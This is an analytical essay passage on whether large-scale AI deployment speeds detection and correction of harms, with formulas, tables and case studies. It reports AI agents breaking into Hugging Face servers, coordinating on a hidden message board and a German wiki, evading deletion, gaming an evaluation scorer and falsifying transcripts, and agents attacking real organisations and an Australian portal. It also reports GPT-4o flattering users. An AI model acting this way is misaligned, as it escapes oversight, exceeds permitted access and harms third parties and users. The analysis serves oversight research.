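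According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July. The company said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with security benchmarks, and that other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected.

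### Whether the volume of activity gave the agents away

Having so many agents helped them, but it also made them easier to notice. By 4 July their traffic was so heavy that the package store stopped working, and the investigation of the outage revealed that agents had taken administrator control of the store. A handful of agents would probably not have caused an outage, and might have kept control for longer.

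The volume of attempts also helped Hugging Face detect the attack. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf described the attack at a conference in Helsinki, and ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the security team first noticed a large number of simultaneous attempts. Some were clumsy, but so many ran in parallel, and in such an unusual way, that the team soon realized this was no ordinary human attack. Hugging Face locked the agents out within about two and a half days. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, took about nine days from the start of the break-in to contain them. The same volume was probably less conspicuous at OpenAI, because a company that runs tens of thousands of test agents expects heavy traffic from them.

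The outage came 53 days after the first note between agents, and it led OpenAI to repair the damaged service and restart the evaluation. The behaviour continued for another two weeks. The volume of activity made one symptom faster to detect, but it would have shortened the whole revision interval only if the people investigating the outage had recognised that the message board was the larger problem.

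Any of the roughly 1,200 agents could have reported the plan, but *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer built on METR's data, says that METR looked for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none. The explainer does quote three agents whose reasoning considered warning a human. As far as anyone knows, the reporting rate q was zero, so adding more agents of the same kind would not have produced a report.

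Another case suggests that volume alone may not be enough. In May 2026, agents that appear to have come from OpenAI began using DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, to exchange messages. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits over May and June, which went undetected until late August. A moderator did start removing pages in June, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which draws on a Reuters report. The agents responded by creating backup pages. The moderator was correcting the results of the activity locally, which did not stop the agents producing them.

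The evidence in this case is less direct, because the two outside researchers who found the edits inferred OpenAI's involvement from usernames and server logs. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had already known about the activity for some weeks. OpenAI said it could not respond properly to findings it had not been allowed to review, and that the activity had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack.

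### How far the incident applies to ordinary use

The July agents ran under conditions that made both cheating and cooperation more likely than they are in a public product. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the agents had no classifiers to block dangerous requests and none of the system prompts or automatic reviews that customers' agents normally have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. This result comes from the company's own test, but it suggests that p is far lower in ordinary use than in the July evaluation.

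About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never intended to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available in a version with more safeguards. The behaviour was therefore not unique to the research model.

The tasks also encouraged cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the specified flaw, which can exceed 22% if models found the right flag for some of them by another route. Agents with impossible tasks had exhausted the legitimate options, and because they all faced the same scorer, a way to fool it would have helped them all. Users of a public service bring much more varied work. A trick that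 helps one agent pass a software test doesn't help another book a hotel, so fewer instances would have reason to adopt it.

The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could redact non-public information from their published account. They reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its analysis and expect others remain. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, apparently as small tests. The agents in these transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, but many transcripts were missing parts, so the investigators believe they had a little over 90% of it. Their approximate counts of agents and messages are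 still more reliable than their explanations of why particular agents acted as they did.

Their work did not cover OpenAI's response or most of what happened before 7 July and after 13 July, so the sequence of corrections is known mainly from the company's own report. They also had no comparison group of agents that could not communicate. The incident shows that agents can spread a discovery within hours and that most of those that see it may adopt it, but not how much less harm the same agents would have done in isolation. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the same tasks with the same number of agents and no shared service for communicating with each other.

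## How reports of harm reach the people who can correct it

An alert about the agents' message board reached OpenAI's staff two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they let the test continue. A warning ends a harm only if it reaches someone who has the authority to act and decides to use it. Engineers then have to build and deploy a fix. Some of these steps go faster when a product has more users, but most depend on how many people are available to do the work.

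### From a harmful action to a correction

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her plan to stop taking her heart medicine is brave. Someone first has to recognise the harm, but she may feel encouraged and notice nothing wrong until she falls ill weeks later. Someone then has to report it, perhaps by pressing a thumbs-down button or writing to the developer. The *reporting rate*, q, is the share of harmful actions for which the developer receives a report or other signal.

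Software pools a report of harm with thousands of others, and a reviewer has to find it or notice a pattern that includes it. Managers then decide whether the problem justifies a change, engineers build and test it, and the change has to reach every server.

| Step | Effect of ten times as many users | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recognises the harm | First recognition probably comes sooner | How visible the harm is |
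| Someone reports it | First report probably comes sooner | How easy it is to report |
| Software pools the reports | Patterns are clearer | Which signals the software counts |
| Reviewers examine the pool | About ten times as much to read | Number of reviewers, quality of automatic sorting |
| Managers decide | More pressure to act, but no more time | Meetings, conflicting evidence |
| Engineers build a change | Little or none | Type of change |
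| The change reaches every instance | May take longer | Number of servers, risk of new faults |

A larger user base produces more reports of a fault, but this advantage can disappear if staff can't review them all. Suppose a service receives 400 reports a day, two of which concern a particular fault, and its staff can read 500. With ten times as many users, 4,000 reports arrive and 20 concern the fault. If the staff still read 500, chosen at random, they will see two or three of the 20, hardly more than before. Automatic sorting can group similar reports so that a person reads one summary instead of 20 complaints, but only if the software detects what the complaints have in common.

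### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. The model wrote responses to prompts, OpenAI scored them using several reward signals, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. The signals covered qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

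A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the new signal seemed reasonable, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

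The rating signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes user ratings as a regular part of training, so it is unclear how much those ratings had influenced earlier versions.

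Before the release, the update did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. The safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users and dangerous subjects. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

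The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favourable automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers it the biggest mistake in the episode.

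The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

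Detection therefore took about three days and the response about two more, so the revision interval, T, was about five days. Strictly, the interval started earlier, because users in the A/B test were already receiving the new model's responses. The prompt change took only hours but was a partial correction. The rollback was a complete correction, but it did not change the training method, so OpenAI also had to revise how it weighted feedback and add sycophancy tests to its release process.

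OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That is an upper bound on the number exposed, since the update was fully released for only part of a week and not everyone used GPT-4o in that time. The number harmed is unknown and must be much smaller, because most conversations give a model little opportunity to encourage a bad decision. But if the flattery led even one in 100,000 weekly users into a serious mistake, that would be 5,000 people.

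### Why the ratings hid the fault

OpenAI had just trained the model to get better thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so a more flattering model could be expected to do better in the test. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the objective included approval but did not adequately represent honest disagreement.

A hypothetical test compares an old model with a new one on 1,000 conversations. In ten of them, the user proposes something rash, such as stopping a necessary medicine. The old model objects, which many users dislike, while the new one encourages the user.

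| Conversations | Approval of old model | Approval of new model |
|---|---|---|
| 990 ordinary | 80% | 82% |
| 10 rash proposals | 40% | 90% |
| All 1,000 | 79.6% | 82.1% |

The pooled score rises by 2.5 points, which looks like a modest improvement. Analysts can usually find harm that an average hides by examining the affected group separately, but here that would make the new model look even better, because approval rises most among the people it endangers. With a hundred times as many ratings, OpenAI would have measured users' approval more precisely but learned nothing more about whether the advice was good.

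Still, the full release revealed within three days the flattery that the A/B test had missed. OpenAI says it was watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but doesn't say which was decisive. Written complaints may have been more useful than ratings, since users can describe flattery in words but not with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The case offers some support for the view that wide use exposes faults, even though pooled approval had been misleading.

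On its alignment blog, OpenAI has since described another way to search past conversations for problems. AI judges look for points where the user's mood worsens, consider whether the model did something wrong, and group the findings by theme. OpenAI does not train models to improve the user's mood, so models are less likely to learn to manipulate this signal. But flattery may well improve a user's mood, so this search could miss the behaviour that caused the trouble in April 2025.

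### Occurrence, recognition, correction and disclosure

Public reports of an incident often give a single delay, which can combine several. The harm first *occurs*, the responsible people *recognise* it, they *correct* it, and they or someone else *disclose* it. The table gives the dates of these events for GPT-4o and for three incidents with AI agents. Its recognition dates are when the AI developer recognised the harm.

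| Case | Occurrence | Recognition | Correction | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | From 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Prompt change 27 April, rollback finished about 29 April | First account that week, full account 2 May |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | Evaluations stopped 23 July | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | Portal taken offline 15 September | Late September |
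| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | Hugging Face's lockout 13 July, evaluation blocked by 20 July | By Hugging Face 16 July, by OpenAI 21 July |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models attacked three real organisations during tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left it available. The objective was also incomplete, because the instructions set no limits on where a model could look. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

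Anthropic's review began on 23 July, 84 to 113 days after the first incidents in April, and found all three incidents in about a day. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records of the tests, but nobody had looked closely enough. Only six of the 141,006 runs reviewed had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the activity, so a developer relying on them to report it would still not have heard about it.

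A correction can be much faster when it needs no human decision. In one of the attacks, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The removal protected other users of the registry but did not lead Anthropic to the tests that had produced the package. Anthropic stopped those tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to examine its own records. Disclosure comes late in one company's response to an incident, but it can lead another company to start recognizing its own.

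OpenAI also found the Medicare incident by going back through its records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get private data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the break-in, following a review of billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds the two delays together, but only the first 55 days were detection time. For the other 29, OpenAI knew about the break-in but had not told the people who could repair the portal.

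The message was then delayed in Australia. It arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday in an inbox for security tips from the public, which also received hoaxes. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking whether the weakness was real only after the weekend. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, and executives took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident four days later. Meanwhile, the government was seeking an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without the government's consent.

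More users would not have sped up any of these steps. The damage seems to have been small, which may partly explain the lack of urgency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But the portal remained open to the same attack for about 88 days, and taking it offline corrected only one weak website, without changing how OpenAI's agents behave when a website blocks them. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

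OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were linked to the Hugging Face case only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Detection was quickest for GPT-4o, the only one of the four cases with a large public user base. In the agent cases, the developers could stop their own tests within a day or so of recognising the problem, because no customers depended on those tests. These comparisons are only suggestive, since users notice flattery much more easily than a break-in at another company. The sample is also biased towards short delays, because undiscovered incidents are missing from the table.

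### Legal deadlines for reporting

Some laws now limit how long a developer may wait before telling the authorities about a serious incident.

| Law | Time allowed for notice | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Mostly from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Already in force |
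| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Already in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

For the general-purpose models, a voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines for a first report. These are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

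These deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident or determines that one has happened, so they don't limit how long detection can take. If Anthropic's incidents had fallen under a 15-day rule, the period would have started in late July, and the three months in which nobody looked would not have counted. A developer that reviews its records less often may have less to report.

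The deadlines also apply only to notifying authorities, so a company can report on time while the harmful behaviour continues. The EU rules for high-risk systems require the provider to investigate and take corrective action without delay after a report, but they don't specify a number of days. Early notice can still shorten the revision interval if an authority warns other developers or presses the company to act.

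Many incidents also fall outside these laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers, roughly, catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen or uncontrolled models, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified. OpenAI took 29 days to contact Services Australia, which is longer than every fixed deadline in the table. But probably none of those deadlines would have applied, and none requires notifying a foreign government agency that runs an affected website.

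OpenAI has voluntary targets for publishing less serious cases. Under its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, any employee can flag a suspected incident. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify an outside organisation. Tom's Hardware notes that cases affecting a third party, like the Medicare incident, fall into this complex group.

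### Acting before feedback arrives

While a report awaits a decision, the service keeps responding to other users. *Online learning*, a branch of machine learning theory, studies how a learner should make a series of decisions as results come in. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) calculated how much worse a learner performs when those results arrive late. One of their examples is an advertising system that has to choose ads for new visitors before it receives data on whether earlier visitors clicked.

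The measure of cost is *regret*, the total reward that the best fixed strategy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. The effect of delay depends mainly on G, the largest number of decisions awaiting results at any one time, but also on how the environment behaves.

In a *stochastic* setting, results vary randomly but the odds stay the same. A learner can then use the result of any earlier trial of an option to judge that option, whatever order the results arrive in. While it waits, it may choose a bad option up to G more times than it otherwise would. Delay therefore adds a fixed amount to the limit on regret. With one good option and one bad one,

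regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + G × (difference in average reward)

In an *adversarial* setting, the theory assumes nothing about how the results arise, and they may change in the worst possible way. An old result may then be out of date by the time it arrives. Joulani and colleagues' solution is to run several copies of a learning algorithm. A copy that is waiting for a result makes no further decisions, so a new decision goes to a free copy, or to a new one if none is free. If up to 99 decisions are outstanding, the method needs 100 copies, each of which learns from only about a hundredth of the decisions. If f(x) is the limit on regret after x decisions without delay, the limit becomes

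(G + 1) × f(x ÷ (G + 1))

For many problems, f(x) grows with the square root of x, so delay multiplies the limit by √(G + 1). The table assumes a million decisions and a limit of 1,000 without delay. For the stochastic setting, it also assumes that the average rewards of the two options differ by 0.5.

| Decisions outstanding | Limit on regret, stochastic | Limit on regret, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
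| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99 | about 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 9,999 | about 6,000 | 100,000 |

The number outstanding is n × T, the same quantity as the latency in Christiano's limit. With a three-day delay, it is about 26,000 for one instance of the hypothetical chat service and 9 billion for the whole service. In the stochastic case, the added regret is at most n × T × the difference in average reward. This upper limit has the same form as H = n × p × h × T, with the difference in reward replacing p × h, and grows in proportion to the number of instances.

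In the adversarial case, the number of instances has a less obvious effect. Over d days, the service makes n × d decisions with about n × T outstanding, so the limit on regret is about

√(n × d × n × T) = n × √(d × T)

Dividing the limit by the number of decisions gives √(d ÷ T) per decision, which does not depend on n. Over 300 days with a three-day delay, the limit is 0.1 per decision, whether there is one instance or 347,000. Without any delay, it would be about 0.0006 for the single instance and 0.000001 for the whole service, because the larger service would learn from far more results. A fixed delay therefore removes a larger service's advantage in learning from experience. Adding instances does not make each action worse under that delay, but total regret can grow in proportion to their number.

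A real service lies somewhere between the two settings. Ordinary questions about cooking or grammar change little from week to week, but attackers change their requests as soon as a developer blocks the old ones. The figures are also limits rather than predictions. Joulani and colleagues showed that their limits are essentially the best possible only when the learner finds out what every option would have earned, which users' reports never reveal. The algorithms also adjust themselves after each result, while a deployed model usually changes only when people change it.

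The theory also assumes that every result eventually arrives and that the delay does not depend on whether the result is good or bad. The GPT-4o update violated both assumptions. A pleased user can press thumbs-up within seconds, while the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear, and the developer may never hear of it. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. When praise arrives sooner than evidence of harm, a developer who acts on the first results will tend to reinforce behaviour that later reports would have shown to be harmful.

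## Whether larger scale brings problems to light sooner

A fault that appears once a month in a small service appears every few minutes in a service 10,000 times as large. More people see it, including some who can recognise it or publicise it. Heavy use can also attract attention, as it did when traffic from OpenAI's agents put a package store out of service. Once engineers find the cause, one repair can protect every user. These points are the main objection to premise 4, that the revision interval does not shrink in proportion to the number of instances.

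### Detection time and total harm

The illustrative calculations below use assumed inputs and do not come from a published study. They use the reporting rate, q, and the *report threshold*, k, the number of reports staff must see before they recognise a problem.

A service with n actions a day and a failure rate of p has n × p failures a day, and n × p × q of them lead to a report. The k-th report therefore arrives, on average, after

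detection time = k ÷ (n × p × q)

Ten times as many actions cut this time to a tenth. To find the harm done in the meantime, multiply the detection time by the daily harm, n × p × h. Both n and p cancel out:

harm before detection = h × k ÷ q

Larger scale does shorten the time it takes to detect a problem. If one failure in 100 leads to a report and staff need five reports to detect the problem, about 500 failures occur first, however large the service is. A large service reaches that number in hours, while a small one takes months.

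The failures continue during the response lag, L, while engineers prepare and deploy a correction. This adds n × p × L × h, which does grow with the number of actions:

total harm = h × (k ÷ q + n × p × L)

The table assumes that one action in a million fails, 1% of failures lead to a report, staff need five reports, and the response takes three days.

| Actions a day | Detection time | Failures before detection | Failures during response | Total |
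|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50 days | 500 | 30 | 530 |
| 167 million | 3 days | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 12 hours | 500 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 billion | 4 hours | 500 | 9,000 | 9,500 |

Increasing scale a hundredfold, from 10 million to 1 billion actions a day, multiplies the number of failures by about 6.6. The two terms are equal at about 167 million actions a day. Well below that point, adding instances hardly changes the total, because faster detection offsets the extra failures. The total grows almost in proportion to scale well above that point, because detection is already so fast that speeding it up further prevents few failures.

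The more effective remedy differs between the two ranges. At 10 million actions a day, halving the number of reports that staff need would prevent 250 failures, while halving the response lag would prevent only 15. At 1 billion, halving the number of reports would still prevent 250, but halving the lag would prevent 1,500.

Each user is safer in the larger service. The service with 1 billion actions has 3.5 failures for every million actions it handles in a day, compared with 53 in the small one. The total number of failures still rises with scale unless the response lag shrinks at least as fast as the number of actions grows. A large company can shorten the lag by paying engineers to be on call all night, but cutting it from three days to one would still leave 1,500 failures, nearly three times as many as in the small service.

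The reply is more persuasive when the total amount of use is fixed. Suppose 100 separate services each perform 10 million actions a day, all have the same fault, and don't share reports. Each has 530 failures before its own correction, or 53,000 in total. One service with the same total traffic has 3,500. This is a good reason for companies that use the same model to pool their reports. It is a weaker reason to prefer one model to many, because separate models would not all have the same fault. If only six of the 100 services had it, they would have 3,180 failures, slightly fewer than the single large service, although the other 94 would have faults of their own.

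### When staff cannot read every report

The formula assumes that staff see every report. In practice, a few reports of a new fault arrive among many complaints about slow answers, refused requests and forgotten passwords. Suppose users send one ordinary complaint for every 1,000 actions, and staff can read 10,000 reports a day, which they choose at random when more arrive.

| Actions a day | Reports received a day | Share that staff read | Reports of the fault read a day | Detection time | Total failures |
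|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | Nearly all | 0.1 | 50 days | 530 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1% | 0.1 | 50 days | 53,000 |

The larger service receives 100 times as many reports of the fault, but its staff read only one in 100 of them. Detection therefore takes 50 days at either scale, and the number of failures rises a hundredfold, in proportion to use. In this case, Premise 4 does not depend on the response lag.

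The developer can avoid this by hiring more reviewers. If one person reads 200 reports a day, the small service needs 50 reviewers and the large one needs 5,000. Software can do part of this work. If it removes 90% of the ordinary complaints and keeps every report of the fault, staff at the large service see one report of the fault a day. Detection takes five days instead of 50, and the total falls to 8,000 failures. But a filter that discards unfamiliar complaints would slow detection.

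### Which harms people report

The reporting rate, q, is the product of several probabilities. If people notice 30% of failures, trace half of those to the AI system, and report 10% of the failures they trace, q is 1.5%.

In medicine, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to official schemes, and researchers have measured how many reactions get reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared these reports with other evidence of how often reactions occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, which implies a q of about 6%. Some studies of general practice found better reporting of serious reactions, but about 80% of those still went unreported.

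The comparison is loose. A chatbot user can press a feedback button in a second, while a doctor may have to fill in a form. But doctors are trained to recognise side effects, and most chatbot users aren't trained to recognise bad medical or legal advice. The next table shows how much q matters in a service with 1 billion actions a day, with the other inputs unchanged from the first example. We again assume that staff see every report.

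| Reporting rate | Failures before detection | Detection time | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 83 | 2 hours | about 3,080 |
| 1% | 500 | 12 hours | 3,500 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 days | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 50 days | 53,000 |

At the lowest rate, the formula predicts nearly as many failures for a service with 10 million actions a day as for the large one, but the small service would take almost 14 years to reach that number. It would have replaced the model long before then. If it did so after one year, it would have had about 3,650 failures without discovering the fault. So for harms that people rarely report, the reply overstates how similar the numbers of failures at small and large services would be.

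Some harms go unreported because people like the behavior that causes them. Users of the flattering version of GPT-4o gave it good ratings, so additional users produced more praise as well as more complaints. Other harms fall on people outside the conversation, who may not know that an AI system was involved and have no feedback button.

Late harms cause a different difficulty. If every report arrives D days after the action that caused it, detection takes D days longer at any scale, and the formula becomes

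total harm = h × (k ÷ q + n × p × (L + D))

Suppose bad dietary advice takes 30 days to make someone ill. More users can't shorten that delay, which in the first example adds 300 failures at 10 million actions a day and 30,000 at 1 billion. The totals rise to 830 and 33,500, so a hundredfold increase in scale produces about 40 times as many failures instead of 6.6 times.

### Three faults in Claude

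In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). The faults were engineering errors, not exploitation of an incomplete objective, but they show how well complaints from a very large user base reveal a fault that the developer's own tests missed.

| Fault | Start | First correction | Time between |
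|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Fix on 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September | 8 days |
| Likely words sometimes dropped when choosing the next one | 25 or 26 August | Rollback on 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | about 10 and 18 days |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The growing number of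 complaints led Anthropic to open an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the fault began.

A lack of affected users can't explain this delay. Claude had millions of users, and about 30% of those who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If five complaints had been enough to reveal the problem, Anthropic would probably have recognised it on the first day.

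A hypothetical calculation suggests why it didn't. Suppose users normally complain about one request in 1,000, and 1% of the requests affected by the fault lead to an additional complaint. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests then adds eight complaints to the usual 100 per 100,000 requests, a rise of 8%. If complaints already vary by 10% from day to day because of news stories or changes to the product, that rise doesn't stand out. Adding users doesn't help, because those events affect all users at once, so the variation doesn't average out. A fault that affects 16% of requests adds 160 complaints to the usual 100, which is hard to miss. If staff react only when complaints rise by a certain percentage, the threshold k grows with the number of users, and the advantage of scale disappears.

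The complaints were also contradictory. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

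The third fault was hard to reproduce even though many instances shared it. It depended on details such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Correcting every instance also took time. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, but it did not reach all of the company's own platform until 16 September or Amazon's Bedrock service until 18 September. Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had identified the root causes and put a mitigation in place for each. An earlier, shorter fault affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours (Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025).

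The case supports part of the reply, since users noticed a decline that evaluations had missed, and Anthropic says their specific examples helped it isolate the causes. But the case gives little support to the claim that a large user base makes detection fast. The clearest signal came after the share of affected requests had risen sharply. The fault with the most obvious symptoms lasted the shortest time, although Anthropic was already investigating when that fault appeared or began soon afterwards.

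### Waymo's cars and school buses

In a second case, the failures were physically dangerous and were recorded whether or not anyone complained. Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on. This resembles exploitation, because the car pursued its goal of keeping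 clear of the bus in a way that endangered children.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | Company monitoring records the first event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal schedule |
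| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA |

Monitoring recorded an event within about a week of the wide release, which fits the claim that faults show up quickly at scale. But the event still had to be recognised as a problem, and the decision came more than five weeks after it was recorded. The update reached the last car 18 days after that decision, about nine weeks after the wide release. That is still much faster than a recall in which thousands of owners each have to take a car to a dealer, so the case supports the claim that one repair can reach a whole fleet.

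On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a single media report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator had no other reports on file. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. In effect, the regulator set a report threshold of one because the service was so large. In the first example, lowering k from five to one would cut the failures before detection from 500 to 100, but would mean investigating more false alarms.

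The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports. An assistant chief of the district's police said its bus drivers had reported none of the incidents. The drivers had been a few metres from driverless cars that were breaking the law, so even a visible harm can go almost entirely unreported by the people best placed to see it. The cameras recorded what the drivers had not reported, and in a letter to Waymo (Austin ISD, 2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week.

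Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. The district took these five as evidence that the fix had failed. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating its fleet, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

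Later violations are better evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists incidents on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and federal investigators mention another on 14 January. Five violations in about eight weeks is 0.6 a week, less than half the earlier rate, although the school holidays account for some of the fall. The lower rate is consistent with Waymo's claim of material improvement, but the update did not end the violations.

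At least one of these violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident of 12 January. The car stopped and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a person in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Violations had also occurred before the faulty release. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025. A single repair reaches every instance but removes only the cause engineers have found, and several causes can produce the same violation.

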